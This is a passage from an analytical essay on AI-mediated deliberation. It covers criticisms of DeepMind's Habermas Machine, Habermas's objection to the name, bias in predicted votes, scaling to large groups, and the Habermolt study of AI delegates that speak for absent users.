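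Across the assembly, opinion shifted in the same direction on several questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit didn't change. Tessler and colleagues connect these shifts with Habermas' idea that free debate leads people towards a common position. But the analysis was exploratory, and 51 per cent support for an asylum policy falls far short of acceptance by everyone it affects. Most people who might seek asylum in Britain live elsewhere and could not have taken part. The assembly also left out the expert testimony that such events normally include, and the machine cannot check facts, so a group's false beliefs may carry over into its agreed statement.

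### Is it a discourse?

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, points out that participants act only four times in a round, writing twice and evaluating twice, always alone. They never answer one another. In the town's case, a taxpayer might write that families should look after their own. The daughter next door could object to the machine's draft, but she could not ask the taxpayer whether he had ever washed his own father. The draft might mention both views even though neither person had defended theirs.

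Private contributions also have advantages, because a confident speaker can't dominate the discussion and nobody has to admit an unpopular opinion publicly. In surveys after the sessions, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Habermas wanted people to exchange reasons free from pressure, but the machine secures that freedom largely by giving up the exchange of reasons.

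Palomo Hernández also objects that the machine takes people's preferences as given and looks for whatever satisfies them best, when deliberation should help people work out what to prefer. He calls its standard of fairness utilitarian, which fits the averaging in the 2022 version better than the later elections, which don't add up scores. His main objection applies to both versions but is slightly too strong, because some participants did change their minds, though they did so on their own after reading a text generated to win their approval.

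This makes approval hard to interpret. Flechtner calls the machine's success "underdetermined", because people would rank a statement highly if they had reasoned their way to common ground, but also if the model had merely found wording that nobody minded. The town's machine might propose that "the service should value what families do while respecting their limits". The father, his daughter and the taxpayer could all approve of that without agreeing whose hours to cut. Flechtner suggests applying the Deliberative Reason Index to the participants to help show whether they reasoned together.

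The third criticism is that agreement has become the goal. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, welcomes AI as an aid to deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and how morally inclusive it is. Palomo Hernández argues that the design leaves no room for a group to conclude that its members' positions are irreconcilable. Tessler and colleagues had already argued that a group statement can describe several views, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a disagreement. However, the voting rule does not require the winning statement to record disagreement fairly. The Schulze method always picks a winner, even if all seven residents consider A, B and C unacceptable, and a user would have to check the separate ratings of agreement to see this.

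### Habermas' own response

Habermas, who died in March 2026, had not agreed to have the machine named after him. In April 2025 the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported his objections, which the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025) summarises. He said that DeepMind was apparently using his name for promotion and that its researchers had misunderstood his theory. The European Cultural Foundation's *The Public Thinker and the Private Platform* (2025) also says the newspaper's investigation showed that he had neither approved the project nor taken part in it. DeepMind replied that it did not intend to use the name for any project or service in future.

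The misunderstanding probably concerns agreement. Tessler and colleagues chose the name because, they write, Habermas proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under idealised conditions. In a 2022 article, which Palomo Hernández quotes, Habermas called consensus in politics "unattainable". People who argue in earnest must be open to agreement, since otherwise they are only trying to get their way, but that doesn't make agreement the purpose of a debate or the measure of its success. Any political decision also remains open to challenge. Zaghouani (2026) reports in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* that Volpe reads Habermas similarly.

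This reading fits Habermas' theory of democracy better than his ethics, where (D) makes agreement essential, as long as good reasons produced it. A system that searches directly for approval can get it without good reasons, and the more drafts it tries, the more likely it is to find a wording that pleases everyone for unrelated reasons. This is a stronger objection to the name "Habermas Machine" than the claim that Habermas did not care about consensus.

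Despite these criticisms, the machine would be a reasonable choice for a town that wanted a quick and fairly balanced summary of what its residents might jointly support.

### Unequal predictions and larger groups

The developers have since discussed several of the machine's weaknesses, and they defend it mainly on the grounds of practical need. In the United States, patients, doctors and advocates helped rewrite the rule for allocating donor kidneys. The new rule won wide praise, but the process took 20 years. A machine that can process everyone's opinion in seconds might bring that kind of consultation to decisions that would otherwise get none.

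Each member has one vote in the simulated election, but the reward model predicts that vote, and the developers acknowledge that its predictions may be more accurate for some people than for others. Language models tend to be less accurate about people who write in non-standard English, for example. The developers compare this to a confusing ballot paper that only some voters struggle with.

Such errors can change which draft wins. Suppose three members of a group prefer draft Y and two prefer draft X. The model always predicts the two correctly but has only an 80 per cent chance of being right about each of the three. If it gets even one of them wrong, X wins the simulated election. The chance of that is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. If the accuracies were reversed, Y would always win. The members can correct the mistake in their own vote only if the system shows them both drafts instead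 of discarding Y beforehand.

The developers suggest letting members see and correct the predictions, and having the system send members a question when a prediction of their preferences is uncertain. Both would bring the procedure closer to Habermas' discourse ethics, because people could dispute the predictions about them. They would also take more of people's time, which the machine is supposed to save.

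Zaghouani proposes a system that would go further by linking each clause of a statement to the contributions behind it, then redrafting the clause without one of them to see whether that contribution had made a difference. Participants could challenge a clause that misrepresented them, each draft would have to list the conflicts it left unresolved, and people would keep a veto over the result. The daughter could then ask why the town's statement described relatives as "willing to help" and find out whether anyone had written that. The proposal still needs testing with real groups.

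Size is a further problem, since the published experiments used groups of at most five. For 1,000 people, the developers imagine 100 tables of ten, with the machine drafting a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for everyone. People could inspect the statements at every level. But if one person at each table cares for a disabled parent, 100 people share a concern that only one person in ten has at any table. Each table's statement might leave it out, and then nobody at the next level would know that it was common. The developers also worry that a machine seeking approval from a large group would produce short, bland statements.

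Some people may not want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it. The effect was strongest among people sceptical of AI. Respondents were judging a description, not a system they had tried, so experience might change their minds. If it doesn't, residents with the most objections to AI will be the least likely to take part when a town uses the machine to decide how it should use AI.

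### Delegates that speak for absent people

Even with a fast mediator, people have to read, write and come back to vote, so some researchers want to give each person an AI delegate that takes part on their behalf. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that set a standard for such delegates: the group should reach the same outcome as it would with the person present. A delegate can meet this standard and still misrepresent the person. If a vote would go 5 to 2, for example, a delegate for one of the two could misreport that person's view without changing the outcome.

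Low and colleagues built a public website, also called Habermolt, to see how delegates behave in practice. A delegate interviews its user and stores what it learns as a written profile. It regularly checks the open discussions and joins those it judges it has enough information about. In each one, it writes an opinion for the user, ranks the candidate statements, and can add a statement of its own. The site uses the Schulze method to pick a winner from the delegates' rankings and recalculates the result whenever anything changes. Users can correct anything their delegate has written, and a weekly email flags an action that might misrepresent them. By the time of the study, the site had 159 delegates and 2,404 opinions.

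The delegates wrote similar opinions. The opinions in a discussion had an average textual similarity, where 1 means identical, of 0.745 when delegates wrote them from stored profiles and 0.649 when they had first interviewed users about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same four words. Delegates that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a wider range of models, were just as similar, and longer profiles did not make opinions more distinctive. The comparison included only 33 opinions from topic interviews, and the users who completed those interviews may already have held more unusual views. Still, the most likely explanation is that delegates fill gaps in what they know about a person with the model's default opinions.

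Flechtner reports a related weakness in models given no profile to work from. Researchers gave 54 models the same surveys as 526 participants in citizens' assemblies and similar events. People averaged 0.34 on the Deliberative Reason Index and models averaged 0.18, so the models were poor substitutes for the people whose reasoning they were supposed to match.

Delegates also tended to settle on vague statements. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using two language models as judges. The site's own method did best at writing statements that delegates would recognise as their own, but scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but its statements represented the delegates less reliably. This trade-off would matter a great deal to the town, because software can't apply a statement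 such as "everyone should get the support they need".

Users can correct their delegates, but of the 91 people whose delegates ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised an opinion. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked, and the site offers no way to tell which. Under Habermas' conditions, their silence could not count as acceptance. Low and colleagues add that deliberation is supposed to change people's minds, and that a user who is absent while the delegates argue can at most read about the result afterwards.

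Suppose the daughter next door told her delegate last year that she was happy to help her father. Since then she has started a new job, and the delegate has used the old answer in ten discussions about home help. If she notices and corrects her profile, the delegate will use the new answer from then on, but she will have to find and change the ten earlier opinions herself.
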